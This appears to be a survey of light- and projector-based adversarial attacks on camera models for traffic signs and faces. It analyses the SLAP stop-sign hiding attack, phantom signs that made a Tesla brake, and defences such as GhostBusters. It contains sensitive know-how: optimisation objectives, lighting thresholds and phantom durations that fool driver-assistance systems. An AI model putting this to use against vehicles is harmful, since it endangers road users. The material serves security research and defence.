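# Laser and projected-light attacks on vision systems: threat models and transfer between detection and recognition

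## How light changes a camera image, and how detection differs from recognition

In a light attack, someone shines light onto an object or into a camera lens to make a computer misread the image. The altered image is an adversarial example, an input changed so that a model gives a wrong output. The better-known physical examples, stickers on road signs and printed spectacle frames, have to be attached or worn. Light needs no contact with the object or the camera, and the alteration disappears when the source is turned off. Researchers have tested projectors, lasers and LEDs against models for traffic signs, traffic lights and faces. Most of this work dates from 2020 to 2024, so its scores describe models from those years.

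In *Optical Adversarial Attack*, Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021) projected a calculated pattern onto a real metal stop sign outdoors, and a model that classifies traffic signs labelled it "Speed 30". The sign's paint and shape were unchanged. They report that uniform light from the projector does not fool most such models, and neither does a pattern computed digitally and projected without adjustment. The label changed only after they corrected the pattern for how the projector, the paint and the daylight would alter its colours.

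### From light to pixel values

That correction is necessary because a pixel does not record the attacker's light directly. It records what the surface sends back. Akiyama, Yamamoto and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reflectance Estimation for Projection-Based Appearance Control in a Dynamic Light Environment*, write the captured light as the surface's reflectance times the sum of projector light and environmental light. The camera then does its part. As Bergmann, Wang and Cremers (2017), in *Online Photometric Calibration of Auto Exposure Video for Realtime Visual Odometry*, describe it, the sensor accumulates light over the exposure time, and anything outside the camera's range comes out as 0 or 255. Put together, and simplified, the value of one colour channel of one pixel is

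$$p = \min\{255,\; e \cdot r \cdot (a + \ell)\}$$

where $e$ is the exposure, $r$ the share of light that the surface reflects in that channel, $a$ the ambient light and $\ell$ the light that the attacker adds. A sticker changes $r$. A projector changes only $\ell$, which is how *SPAA* (2020), a paper on projector attacks against image classifiers, separates the two kinds of attack. The formula leaves out noise, the darkening of images towards their edges and the uneven way in which real cameras turn light into numbers. It also treats the colour channels as independent, whereas Gnanasambandam and colleagues let them mix.

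In an invented example, red paint reflects 40% of red light and 3% of green and blue, the white letters reflect 80% of all three, the ambient light is 100 units in each channel, and $e$ is 1.

| Light added to the sign | Red paint (R, G, B) | White letters (R, G, B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40, 3, 3 | 80, 80, 80 |
| 200 units of green | 40, 9, 3 | 80, 240, 80 |
| 200 units of red | 120, 3, 3 | 240, 80, 80 |
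| 900 units of white | 255, 30, 30 | 255, 255, 255 |

No entry falls below the first row, because projected light can only add brightness. At a fixed exposure, an attacker can't darken a surface, so light can't reproduce the effect of a black sticker. There are two partial ways around this. Gnanasambandam and colleagues start from even grey light over the whole object and let the pattern dip below that level in places, though never below the level with the projector off. The camera can also darken the image by lowering its exposure. If extra light in the scene leads it to halve its exposure, an unlit white patch drops from 80 to 40.

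The second row shows why red paint is hard to recolor with light. Strong green light turns the letters vivid green but leaves the paint red. To make the paint yellow, with as much green as red, the attacker would need more than 1,200 units of green light, twelve times the ambient level. Real signs differ from these figures only in detail. The US federal specification, as reproduced by FindLaw, has red sign sheeting reflect between 2.5% and 15% of daylight, measured by overall brightness, and white sheeting at least 15%, 27% or 40%, depending on the type of sheeting. Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) found the same limit in *SLAP*, a study of projector attacks on stop signs. Most projections on a stop sign come out reddish, whereas a patch can be black or white.

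In the last row, the red channel has saturated. The paint should read 400 and the letters 800, but both read 255, so the edge between them remains only in the green and blue channels. *Anti-Aliasing Snapshot HDR Imaging Using Non-Regular Sensing* (2026) describes saturation as the upper limit on what a sensor can distinguish and noise as the lower limit. Saturation can erase the attacker's pattern as well as the features a model relies on. Gnanasambandam and colleagues computed a pattern for one setting of the camera's light sensitivity. It still worked at a quarter, half and double that setting, but at four times the setting many pixels saturated and the attack failed.

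In the object-side attacks described so far, the light reaches the camera by reflecting off the object, whereas in a camera-side attack it goes straight into the lens. *GhostImage* (2020) studies camera-side attacks with a projector. It models a camera that receives the projector's light together with the light reflected off the object, then adjusts its exposure to the total. Because the attacker's light doesn't reflect off the object, it isn't scaled by $r$. If 250 units reach the same pixels directly, the red paint reads 255, 253, 253 and the letters 255, 255, 255, so the sign looks white. Raising the paint's green channel that far by reflection would take more than 8,000 units, so the paint's colour severely limits object-side attacks but hardly affects camera-side ones.

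Ambient light matters to both because the effect depends on how strong the added light is relative to it. Lovisotto and colleagues give about 500 lux (the unit of light falling on a surface) for an office and about 18,000 for a sunny day. An extra 2,000 lux would multiply the light on a sign in the office by five, but on a sunlit sign by only about 1.1.

### Finding an object and naming it

How a model processes the altered pixels depends on its task. A detector receives the whole frame and returns boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Two detectors common in these studies are YOLOv3 and Mask-RCNN. YOLOv3 divides the image into grids of three sizes and makes predictions for the cells in a single pass. Mask-RCNN uses one network to propose regions that may hold an object and a second to label them. Both then discard boxes that overlap heavily with one another. An object counts as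 found only if a box with the right label scores above a threshold, which Lovisotto and colleagues set at 0.4 for YOLOv3 and 0.6 for Mask-RCNN. With these thresholds, a stop-sign box that scores 0.5 counts as a detection only for YOLOv3.

A recogniser identifies what a given image or crop shows. A traffic-sign recogniser takes a small cutout, 32 pixels square in the two that Lovisotto and colleagues attacked, and returns a probability for each type of sign. It doesn't search for the sign, so in their tests the researchers marked the sign's position by hand and used a tracking program to follow it from frame to frame. In a car, another component would have to find the sign first.

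A typical face recogniser turns a cropped face into a long list of numbers, called an identity vector, and reports a match if it is similar enough to a known person's vector. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks on such systems into dodging, where the system fails to recognise the true person, and impersonation, where it accepts the face as a chosen other person. Impersonation is usually harder because it has to bring the vector close to the chosen person's, while dodging only has to move it away from the true person's.

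Attackers also compute patterns differently for the two tasks. Against detectors, Lovisotto and colleagues minimised the sum of the stop-sign probabilities over all the boxes that the model returned, since one surviving box is enough for a detection. Against recognisers, they minimised the stop-sign probability of the single crop. A detector can also return no boxes, whereas in a recogniser that spreads its probability over a fixed list of signs, lowering the probability of "stop" raises that of at least one other sign.

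An attack can therefore cause several kinds of failure. A hiding attack makes a detector miss an object, a creating attack makes it report an object that isn't there, and an altering attack changes an object's label. In 100 video frames of a lit stop sign, for example, a detector might draw no box in 30, draw a box labelled "speed limit" in 20 and get the other 50 right. The attack success rate, the share of images or frames in which the attacker's goal is met, is then 30% for hiding and 20% for altering. It is 50% if the goal is that no box says "stop sign", which is how Lovisotto and colleagues count. If the sign is cropped from the 30 frames that had no box, a recogniser may well label every crop correctly. Failing to find an object is different from mislabelling one the model has already been given, so the rate of one can't be substituted for the rate of the other.

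Published success rates for these attacks measure different things. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), on attacks against traffic-light detectors, describes an earlier test on the driving software Apollo that counted an attack as successful if the light went undetected, the box missed the light's true position or the colour was wrong. It also reviews a laser study that tested only recognition of the traffic light's state, not detection. Gnanasambandam and colleagues required a specific wrong label in each of 64 trials on household objects and succeeded in 31 (48%). Their results ranged from 16 out of 16 on a cardigan to 3 out of 16 on a teddy bear, a difference they attribute to the objects' surfaces.

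An attack's success rate also needs a baseline. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks for deep learning computer vision systems*, count an example as adversarial only if the model is right before the change and wrong after it, and a person is right both times. If a recogniser already misreads some clean frames, counting those errors overstates the attack's effect.

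### What the attacker must know and control

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can control. For light attacks it comes down to eight questions.

- What is the goal? It may be hiding, creating or altering, and an altering attack may aim at one chosen label (a targeted attack) or at any wrong one (untargeted).
- Where does the light land, on the object or in the lens?
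- What line of sight does the attacker need? In the stop-sign study the attacker needs a position from which the sign is visible, and no access to the sign itself. A camera-side attacker needs a clear path to the lens, which on a car keeps moving.
- What does the attacker know about the model and the camera?
- How much control is there over colour and pattern? A projector can show a full picture, while a plain laser beam offers one colour and a spot or a line.
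- Does the timing matter, and to what precision?
- Would people notice?
- How bright are the surroundings?

Standard terms describe how much an attacker knows about the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals and can calculate how each change in the input affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access and either queries the model and observes its outputs or builds the pattern on a different model and hopes that it carries over. Surveys define "grey-box" differently. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) uses it for patterns carried over from another model, while Fang and colleagues use it for partial knowledge of the target. Success against a different model that does the same task is called cross-model transfer. Success against a model that does a different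 task, such as when a pattern made for a detector is tried on a recogniser, is called cross-task transfer and is harder to achieve. Knowledge of the camera is separate from knowledge of the model, so an attacker who has all of the network's weights can still fail if the exposure differs from what they expected.

The evidence that people would not notice light-based attacks is weaker than the papers' abstracts suggest. Fang and colleagues write that people can easily overlook optical perturbations because they resemble natural effects of light. Gnanasambandam and colleagues conclude that their own projections could not go unnoticed, because the pattern has to be strong enough to survive the optics and fool the model. For projected colour, the second view seems better supported because it comes with measurements. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) instead uses near-infrared light against sign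 classifiers, because people cannot see it but a camera without a suitable filter can detect it.

### Alignment, colour and shape

Alignment is how closely the light must match its target. Spatial alignment means that the pattern falls on the right parts of the object and works from wherever the camera is. The pattern on the metal stop sign kept working when the researchers moved their camera by 30 degrees, but stopped working when the camera zoomed out too far. *VIPA* (2026) optimises one projection for many viewpoints and several classifiers at once. Temporal alignment means that the light is timed to the camera's exposure. A steady projection needs almost no temporal alignment, but flickering light may need a good deal, especially with a rolling shutter, which exposes image rows one after another.

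The usual way to loosen spatial alignment is expectation over transformation: optimising a pattern over many simulated angles, distances and lighting conditions so that it survives them. With $\delta$ for the pattern, $t$ for a randomly drawn set of conditions and $J$ for the score that the attacker wants to lower, the method looks for

$$\arg\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\,\big[\, J(f(t(x, \delta))) \,\big]$$

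where $x$ is the scene, $f$ the model and $T$ the range of conditions. Say that one pattern cuts the stop-sign score to 0.05 from straight ahead but leaves it at 0.90 from the side, and that another gives 0.25 from both. The averages are 0.475 and 0.25, so the method picks the second, which also stays below a threshold of 0.4 from either position. Lovisotto and colleagues varied viewing angle, rotation, brightness, the size of the sign in the image and the background. The method gives no assurance about conditions outside the simulated range.

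Colour dependence and shape dependence are easy to confuse because a projected pattern has both a colour and a shape. A result depends on colour if it changes with the hue of the light or surface while the layout stays fixed, and on shape if it changes with the outline or arrangement while the colours stay fixed. Uniform light is a useful control because it adds brightness without a pattern, and it did not affect the sign model in the opening example. Lovisotto and colleagues found that Mask-RCNN sometimes recognised a stop sign from its octagonal silhouette alone, or from a faded reflection of the sign in a window. Recolouring the face of a sign does little against a model that can recognise the sign by its outline. A model that classifies the state of a traffic light has much less other information to use if the colour is wrong.

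## A projector aimed at a stop sign

SLAP (short-lived adversarial perturbations) is useful for comparing detection with recognition because Lovisotto and colleagues used the same method against both. They projected computed patterns onto a real stop sign and tested two detectors, YOLOv3 and Mask-RCNN, and two sign recognisers, Lisa-CNN and Gtsrb-CNN, named after the American and German road-sign datasets they were trained on.

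In this threat model, the attacker wants an approaching car to miss the stop sign and drive on. The car relies on its cameras to find signs, and the attacker needs only a line of sight to the sign. A sticker would hide the sign from every passing car until someone noticed it, but an attacker can project light onto the sign for just one car and leave no trace.

The main results are white-box. Lovisotto and colleagues also tested each pattern on models it wasn't computed for, and those results were much more mixed. The attacker doesn't need the car's camera, or even the same type of camera. The researchers measured the sign's colours with a webcam and then filmed the attack with a phone.

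The attack is untargeted, so its goal is easier than that of Gnanasambandam and colleagues, who aimed for the label "Speed 30". Against the recognisers, the attack succeeds on a frame if "stop" gets a probability below 0.5.

### Measuring which colours the sign can take

How the lit sign looks to the camera depends on the paint's reflectance, the ambient light, the projector's strength and the camera's exposure. Several of these are hard for an attacker to find out, so Lovisotto and colleagues measured the combined effect instead of calculating it.

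They first recorded the sign with the projector dark, then under each of 27 projected plain colours, made from three levels each of red, green and blue. The camera's sensor is noisy in dim light, so they took the median of ten frames for each colour. The camera also takes a few frames to settle after the light changes, so they left ten unlit frames between colours.

Next they grouped the pixels by the colour of the surface underneath and averaged each group. Every measurement then becomes a triple: the surface colour $c_s$, the projected colour $c_p$ and the colour $c_o$ that the camera recorded. To these triples they fitted a small neural network $\mathcal{P}$ with two hidden layers, choosing its parameters $\theta$ to minimise the total error

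$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{c_s,\, c_p} \big\lVert \mathcal{P}_{\theta}(c_s, c_p) - c_o \big\rVert_1$$

The fitted network predicts the recorded colour for any projected colour, including colours not used to fit it. Its reported error is less than 1% per colour channel.

Unlike a lookup table of measured colours, the network is also differentiable. Lovisotto and colleagues could therefore calculate how a small change in the projected colour would change the camera's image and, in turn, the stop-sign score. This let them adjust the projection by gradient descent, a long series of small steps that each lower the score.

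The fitted colours confirm that red paint limits what the projector can display. It could produce blue tones on the white letters and border, but only shades of red on the paint. Each fit applies only to one surface under one level of ambient light, so Lovisotto and colleagues repeated it for each of the five light levels they tested indoors.

A stop sign is a favourable target because it is flat and because, they found, its reflective material makes the attack easier. They also photographed successful attacks on a give-way sign and a bottle, without reporting rates, and noted that curved objects would need a model of how the surface distorts the pattern. *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Yan and Liu, 2024) adds such a model. It keeps the measured colour network and adds a thin-plate spline, a smooth warp that predicts how a flat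 image bends across a car's body. Like the stop-sign attack, this is a white-box hiding attack. The paper reports success rates of up to 100% against YOLOv3 and Mask-RCNN, tested indoors in low ambient light on a one-tenth scale model car.

### Optimising 625 coloured cells

The SLAP pattern is a grid of 25 by 25 single-colour cells, so the optimisation sets 625 colours. The coarse grid helps keep the pattern visible at a distance, where finer detail would be lost. In the simulated images the sign was between 25 and 90 pixels across, so a cell spanning one twenty-fifth of the sign was never smaller than about one pixel.

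As described earlier, the optimisation lowers the summed box scores for detectors and a single score for recognisers. With $B$ for the set of boxes and $p_{\text{stop}}$ for the probability of a stop sign, the two losses are

$$J_{\text{detector}} = \sum_{b \in B} p_{\text{stop}}^{(b)} \qquad\qquad J_{\text{recogniser}} = p_{\text{stop}}$$

Suppose a detector proposes three overlapping boxes on the sign, with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. The loss is the sum of the scores, 1.8. If a pattern cuts only the highest score to 0.1, the loss is still 1.0, and the box at 0.7 is enough for a detection. To minimise the sum, the optimisation has to lower all three scores.

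The rest of the objective is the same for all four models:

$$\min_{w}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T,\; m \sim M}\Big[ J\big(f(t + m \cdot \mathcal{P}(x, w))\big) \Big] \;+\; \lambda \big\lVert \mathcal{P}(x, w) - x \big\rVert_p \;+\; \mathrm{TV}(w)$$

Here $x$ is the image of the unlit sign, $w$ the projected pattern and $\mathcal{P}(x,w)$ the predicted appearance of the lit sign. The random transformation $m$ tilts and resizes the lit sign and places it in a road scene $t$, and $f$ is the model under attack. The term with $\lambda$ penalises patterns that change the sign's pixel values a lot, but it does not measure how noticeable the change would be to a passer-by.

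The last term, total variation, measures smoothness by adding up the absolute differences between neighbouring cells. A row with brightness 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while the row 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. A slight camera blur would turn the first row a nearly even grey but leave the two halves of the second distinct. Penalising variation therefore favours patterns that a real camera can resolve.

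The average over $t$ and $m$ is expectation over transformation, and most of the work lies in choosing the simulated views. Lovisotto and colleagues

- tilted the sign by up to 30 degrees about each axis and rotated it by up to 5 degrees;
- raised or lowered its brightness by up to 13 on the 0 to 255 scale;
- stretched it, because YOLOv3 and similar detectors squash a wide camera image into a square before processing it;
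- mounted it on a post at the roadside, since earlier work had found that detectors use the post as evidence of a sign.

They set the minimum sign size to the smallest at which the detector still found the unlit sign with high confidence. The optimisation ran for 50 rounds of 600 new images each, or 30,000 in all, with extra steps on the 20% of batches where the pattern did worst. For YOLOv3, it took less than ten minutes on one graphics card.

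Before filming, the researchers warped the projected image to match the sign's outline. Their simulation tilts and shrinks the pattern and the sign together, so it accounts for camera movement but not for the pattern shifting across the sign. The success rates therefore apply to a closely fitted projection.

### How often the models missed the sign

Indoors, Lovisotto and colleagues varied the ambient light on the sign from 120 to 600 lux. The projector could add about 800 lux at full white. The second column below gives the maximum contrast, which is the total light on the sign with the projector at full white divided by the ambient light alone. The other columns give the share of frames in which each model missed the stop sign under the projected pattern computed for that model.

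| Ambient light (lux) | Contrast | YOLOv3 | Mask-RCNN | Gtsrb-CNN | Lisa-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 7.7 | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 180 | 5.4 | 99.9% | 91.0% | 85.7% | 100.0% |
| 300 | 3.7 | 96.5% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 100.0% |
| 440 | 2.8 | 49.5% | 3.3% | 43.7% | 97.4% |
| 600 | 2.3 | 17.8% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 57.5% |

At 120 lux the attack works on every model tested, with the camera 1 to 12 metres away and up to 30 degrees to either side. At 600 lux only Lisa-CNN still misses the sign in most frames.

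The contrast column explains the general decline. At 120 lux of ambient light, the projector can make a patch of the sign up to $(120 + 800)/120 \approx 7.7$ times as bright as it is without the projection. At 600 lux the factor is $(600 + 800)/600 \approx 2.3$, so the attacker can produce a much narrower range of colours.

The camera's exposure shows the same effect. The webcam used to measure the colours automatically shortened its exposure from 33 milliseconds at 120 lux to 9 milliseconds at 600 lux. This keeps the sign without the projection at roughly the same brightness in the image, but it cuts the projector's contribution to about 27% of what it was, if the sensor's other settings stay the same.

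Lovisotto and colleagues conclude that a daytime attack is feasible only below about 400 lux of ambient light, on dark overcast days or near sunrise and sunset. Even that limit seems too high for Mask-RCNN, which still found the sign in 86% of frames at 300 lux. On a sunny day of 18,000 lux, the contrast would be 1.04. To match the contrast of the 120-lux test, an attacker would need 120,000 lux of projected light, 150 times what the researchers had.

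Models differ widely under the same ambient light, even when they perform the same task. At 300 lux, one detector (YOLOv3) and one recogniser (Lisa-CNN) still fail in nearly every frame, while Mask-RCNN has largely recovered and Gtsrb-CNN reads the sign correctly about half the time. The attack's success rates differ by 82 points between the two detectors and by 52 between the two recognisers, but the detectors' average is only 19 points below the recognisers'. Testing only YOLOv3 and Gtsrb-CNN would have suggested that detectors are easier to fool, and testing only Mask-RCNN and Lisa-CNN would have suggested the opposite.

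These percentages are less precise than they look, because the 3,438 to 7,862 frames behind each one come from videos of a single sign, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Lisa-CNN also makes a few errors in the 180 lux baseline, with the projector off, so the attack may not account for all of its failures.

The paper also reports two conflicting sets of white-box results. The figures above come from its table of transfer results, the only one that covers all four models. In its table of defences, Gtsrb-CNN misses the sign in 56.5% of frames at 300 lux rather than 48.0%, and in 56.3% at 440 lux rather than 43.7%. Lisa-CNN misses it in 69.1% at 600 lux rather than 57.5%. Lovisotto and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The overall decline remains, but a ten-point gap between two models shouldn't be treated as evidence that one is more vulnerable. At 440 lux, for instance,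 YOLOv3 fails more often than Gtsrb-CNN by one table and less often by the other.

### Simulated and real success

These differences were hard to predict from the optimisation losses. At 300 lux, the final loss, summed over a batch of 20 simulated images, was 0.68 for YOLOv3, 0.86 for Mask-RCNN, 0.89 for Gtsrb-CNN and 1.03 for Lisa-CNN. That is at most about 0.05 per image, so in simulation the patterns had almost eliminated every model's stop-sign score. But on real video, Mask-RCNN found the sign in 86% of frames and Lisa-CNN in none. Something missing from the simulation must have helped Mask-RCNN and, to a lesser degree, Gtsrb-CNN.

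The sign's shape may explain Mask-RCNN's resistance to the attack, since the model sometimes recognised a stop sign from its silhouette alone and a projection inside the outline leaves that intact. Even at 120 lux, Mask-RCNN resisted the attack best at short distances, where the outline is largest in the image. Lovisotto and colleagues suggest that the more complex model has learned more robust features and that its separate network for proposing regions may also help, but they didn't test either explanation. They also note that Mask-RCNN is slower, taking about 300 milliseconds per image compared with about 22 for YOLOv3. YOLOv3 is also a detector, and it failed in 96.5% of the frames at 300 lux, so reliance on shape can't be a general property of detectors.

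Physical attacks often work less well in the real world than in simulation. Biton, Shams and colleagues measured this gap for printed patches in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025). Their patches cut the average confidence of two detectors from 0.97 to 0.66 when pasted into the image digitally, but only to 0.90 when printed and attached to the real objects. They avoided simulation by projecting a pattern onto the object, photographing it, updating the pattern from the photograph and repeating. This method needs no colour model because each photograph already contains the effects of the paint, the ambient light and the camera. In the laboratory, it reduced YOLOv3's confidence in a small stop sign to 0, while a printed patch left it at 1.00.

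Their results on surface colour support the limit found with SLAP's colour network. Projected patterns reduced a detector's confidence to zero on white, light grey and yellow cups. The drop was 78% on a green cup, 46% on an orange one and 45% on a blue one.

The two studies seem to disagree about ambient light. Biton and colleagues found no significant effect between 100 and 400 lux and conclude that the method is robust to lighting conditions. Their evidence is weak because they used a small patch on a toy car, and the median drop in confidence was only 13% at 100 lux, 11% at 200 and 9% at 400. When the typical effect is this small in dim light, it can't shrink much further in brighter light. Distance mattered far more in their test. The median drop rose from under 1% at half a metre to 77% at a metre and a half, and beyond that YOLOv3 missed the toy car even without a projection. SLAP measured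 missed frames on a full-size sign, using patterns that worked almost perfectly in dim light, so it provides better evidence on the effect of ambient light.

### A drive past the sign

Lovisotto and colleagues also tested the attack outdoors on a private road, shortly before sunset, when the ambient light on the sign was about 120 lux. A car approached the sign at 10 to 15 kilometres an hour with its headlights on, and a phone inside it filmed from about 18 metres away until the sign left the frame at about 7 metres. They reused the patterns from the indoor tests at 120 lux without measuring the colours again. Both recognisers failed in 100% of frames, and both detectors failed in over 77%.

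The reuse matters for the threat model because an attacker could prepare patterns for several light levels in advance. The headlights made no noticeable difference. The researchers thought high beams would weaken the projection, but they didn't test them. Lovisotto and colleagues also filmed drives at 190, 280 and 450 lux and plotted the results in an earlier version of the paper, but they state rates only for the darkest run.

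The 100% result for the recognisers depends on the hand-marked crops described earlier. In a car with a separate detection stage, a sign that the detector missed would never reach the recogniser.

Fooling the detectors in 77% of frames may not be enough to fool a commercial car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested printed patches, not light, on four commercial car models. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack, source model and car, but worked reliably in the other two. One likely reason is that the cars store a detected sign's type and position until they have passed it, so a hiding attack must succeed at every moment when the car could register the sign.

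Suppose a car has ten independent chances to notice the sign and the attack succeeds at each with probability 0.77. The probability that it succeeds all ten times is $0.77^{10}$, or about 7%. At 0.99 it would be 90%. Real frames aren't independent, and misses may cluster at certain distances, so neither number is a forecast. Still, Wang and colleagues found that some published attacks with success rates of roughly 50% to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less once they took this memory into account, even with white-box access. By that standard, SLAP would still threaten a car with such a memory at 120 lux indoors, where its success rates are near-perfect, but would not for most models at 300 lux and above.

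SLAP's four targets are also from an earlier generation of vision models. They are all convolutional networks, the standard design at the time. According to *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026), light attacks have since still focused on such networks, and mostly on narrow applications like traffic signs, rather than on newer models that process images and text together.

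### Three defences, tested on recognisers

Lovisotto and colleagues tested three defences, only on the two recognisers. The defences were designed for image classification, and at the time researchers had done less work on protecting detectors. The results therefore don't apply to YOLOv3 or Mask-RCNN.

SentiNet is designed to detect adversarial patches such as stickers. It finds the region of an image that most influenced the model's decision, pastes that region onto other images, and checks whether they also get the wrong label. A typical patch causes the same error in other images, so SentiNet can detect it. A SLAP pattern covers the whole sign, so no small region dominates the decision. The attack evaded SentiNet in 93% to 100% of the tested frames, depending on the model and the light. Lovisotto and colleagues built their own version of SentiNet with a finer method for finding the influential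 region, because the original was too coarse for such small images.

Input randomisation resizes and pads each image at random before the model processes it, to try to disrupt a finely tuned pattern. Adversarial training adds altered images to the training data so the model learns to label them correctly. The table shows the share of frames in which the attack succeeded against each defence.

| Model and ambient light | No defence | Input randomisation | Adversarial training |
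|---|---|---|---|
| Gtsrb-CNN, 120 lux | 100.0% | 99.6% | 20.2% |
| Gtsrb-CNN, 300 lux | 56.5% | 86.8% | 48.2% |
| Gtsrb-CNN, 600 lux | 12.8% | 51.4% | 10.9% |
| Lisa-CNN, 120 lux | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.1% |
| Lisa-CNN, 300 lux | 99.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Lisa-CNN, 600 lux | 69.1% | 95.7% | 0.0% |

Randomisation failed as a defence, which is unsurprising because the researchers had optimised the pattern over thousands of random views. In brighter light it even raised the attack's success rate, probably because of the recognisers rather than the attack. Lovisotto and colleagues note that the original models had seen too little variation in training and lose accuracy when their input is resized. Any resulting failure to read "stop" counts as a success for the attacker.

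Adversarial training looks much better, and it reduced accuracy on ordinary test images by less than half a percentage point. But the comparison is flawed because the attack was optimised for the original weights, whereas Lovisotto and colleagues rewrote both networks and trained them from scratch to make the defended models. Any retrained network would be a new target for the attack, even without adversarial examples in its training data.

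The extended results include such controls and show how much retraining alone achieves. At 120 lux, the pattern that fooled the original Lisa-CNN in 100% of frames fooled the ordinarily retrained version in 0.0%. For Gtsrb-CNN, the paper's tables disagree about which network the 16.1% figure belongs to. The extended table gives 16.1% for the ordinarily retrained network and 0.0% for the adversarially trained one, while the table in the main text gives 16.1% for the adversarially trained network.

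The main text is probably right, because the disputed column's values across the five light levels (16, 28, 43, 44 and 8%) are close to those in the defence table for adversarial training (20, 24, 48, 40 and 11%). If so, ordinary retraining protected Gtsrb-CNN completely and adversarial training did worse. Whichever labels are correct, most of the apparent benefit comes from changing the weights.

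A fair test would also give the attacker white-box access to the retrained recogniser, who could then run the same optimisation against it. Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adapt the attacker to the retrained model, and they report no result for that case.

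## Projected images of people and signs that are not there

The stop-sign projection altered how a real object looked. In a creating attack, the light can instead form a picture of whatever the attacker wants the car to react to. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues call such a picture a phantom, meaning a flat image from a projector or screen that an advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS) treats as a real object. These systems use cameras and other sensors to warn the driver or to brake and steer the car.

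The attacker in this threat model wants the car to brake, stop or show a false warning. They need to control, for a fraction of a second, what appears on a surface the car's camera can see, such as a road, a wall or a hacked digital billboard. They don't need the model's weights, a copy of the camera or a computed pattern, so the attack is black-box and requires no queries.

Nassi and colleagues tested two commercial products: the Tesla Model X, with two generations of its driving computer (HW 2.5 and HW 3), and the Mobileye 630, an add-on camera that alerts the driver but doesn't control the car.

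A phantom is an unusual adversarial example because part of the model's output is correct. A recogniser that labels a picture of a stop sign "stop" has named it correctly, but it is a mistake to treat the picture as a sign that applies to the road. Nassi and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to a flaw in how developers train detectors, which learn only from real objects.

### What the cars did

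In the pedestrian test, the researchers projected an image of a person onto a closed road and drove the Tesla towards it with cruise control set to 18 miles per hour. The car displayed a pedestrian and braked to 14 miles per hour, which is a clear reaction to the projection but not an emergency stop.

In *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) inserted a stop sign into the upper left corner of a fast-food advertisement for half a second and played the advertisement on a television in the middle of a campus road. A Tesla driving on Autopilot stopped in the road.

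The car also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, neither of which could have measured a solid person or sign where the phantom appeared, but the car still relied on the camera. Nassi and colleagues suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car brakes for anything that one sensor detects. This would be reasonable for real pedestrians, since ignoring one is worse than braking unnecessarily, but under such a policy extra sensors don't automatically protect against phantoms.

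To find the shortest phantom that worked, the researchers showed the Tesla 24 videos of a stop sign on a screen two metres ahead. The sign lasted one frame in the first video, two in the second and so on up to 24 frames, or one second. According to Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020), a news summary of the work, the Tesla reacted reliably to phantoms lasting at least 0.42 seconds, and the Mobileye to those lasting at least an eighth of a second. At 18 miles per hour, a car travels about 3.4 metres in 0.42 seconds.

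The Tesla threshold comes from few trials. A ten-frame sign fits into a 24-frame second in 15 different positions, and the video showed each position once, so 100% at that length means 15 out of 15. The project page gives 125 milliseconds as the duration of a sign that stopped a Tesla, while the demonstration paper gives 500, which fits the measured threshold better. A phantom that lasts long enough to stop the Tesla reliably, about half a second, is also long enough for a driver who happens to be looking at the billboard to see.

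### Wrong colours worked, wrong outlines didn't

In *MobilBye*, an earlier study of the Mobileye device, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) projected speed-limit signs onto a white screen and drove a car towards them at about 25 kilometres an hour. They changed one property of the sign at a time, which separates colour from shape unusually well.

The device still reported every recoloured sign, including a black-and-white one. The researchers then kept the speed limit but replaced the sign's round outline with a triangle, a rectangle, a pentagon, a hexagon, a star, an arrow or an irregular polygon, and the device reported none of these signs. It never detected signs less than 16 centimetres across, and it detected larger ones from roughly 5 to 16 metres away.

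They conclude that the device relies only on a sign's shape, but their own test of speed values suggests that it also checks the number. Of 21 values that real signs don't use, the device ignored 15, including 27, 43 and 200. It displayed 69 as 60, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110. More likely, the device needed a round outline and digits resembling a speed limit it could recognise, and colour contributed little.

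A projection lasting 100 milliseconds was enough, and shorter ones failed, perhaps because of the camera's frame rate. This roughly agrees with the later figure of an eighth of a second. The attack worked at all hours but best in the evening and at night. During a drive through a city, a projection from a drone made the device display a limit of 90 kilometres an hour on a street where the limit was 30.

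These results explain why a phantom is much easier to make than the pattern that hid the stop sign, which had to suit the sign's paint and fit its outline. A phantom's outline is part of the projected image, so the image doesn't have to line up with anything. Its colours can be wrong as long as the edges between light and dark remain visible. Those edges are also easier to produce on a plain wall or road, which reflects light more evenly than red paint beside white letters.

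A phantom sign can work even where a real sign would be unlikely. The Tesla treated a stop sign as real when it appeared in the corner of an advertisement on a television standing in a traffic lane. *bAdvertisement* (2022) hides a phantom road sign in a printed advert instead of projecting it, so the attacker doesn't need to be at the roadside.

### Checking context, surface, light and depth

If a detector can't tell pictures from objects, a second model can check each detection before the car acts on it. Nassi and colleagues built such a check, called GhostBusters, from four small neural networks that each receive different information about a detected sign:

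- **Context:** the area around the sign, with the sign itself blanked out. A sign belongs on a post and not in the sky or on a tree.
- **Surface:** the cropped sign in full colour, where bricks or leaves may show through a projection.
- **Light:** the brightness of each pixel, since a projected sign tends to shine more than a painted one.
- **Depth:** the apparent movement of each part of the image between frames. As the car moves, nearby things shift more than distant ones.

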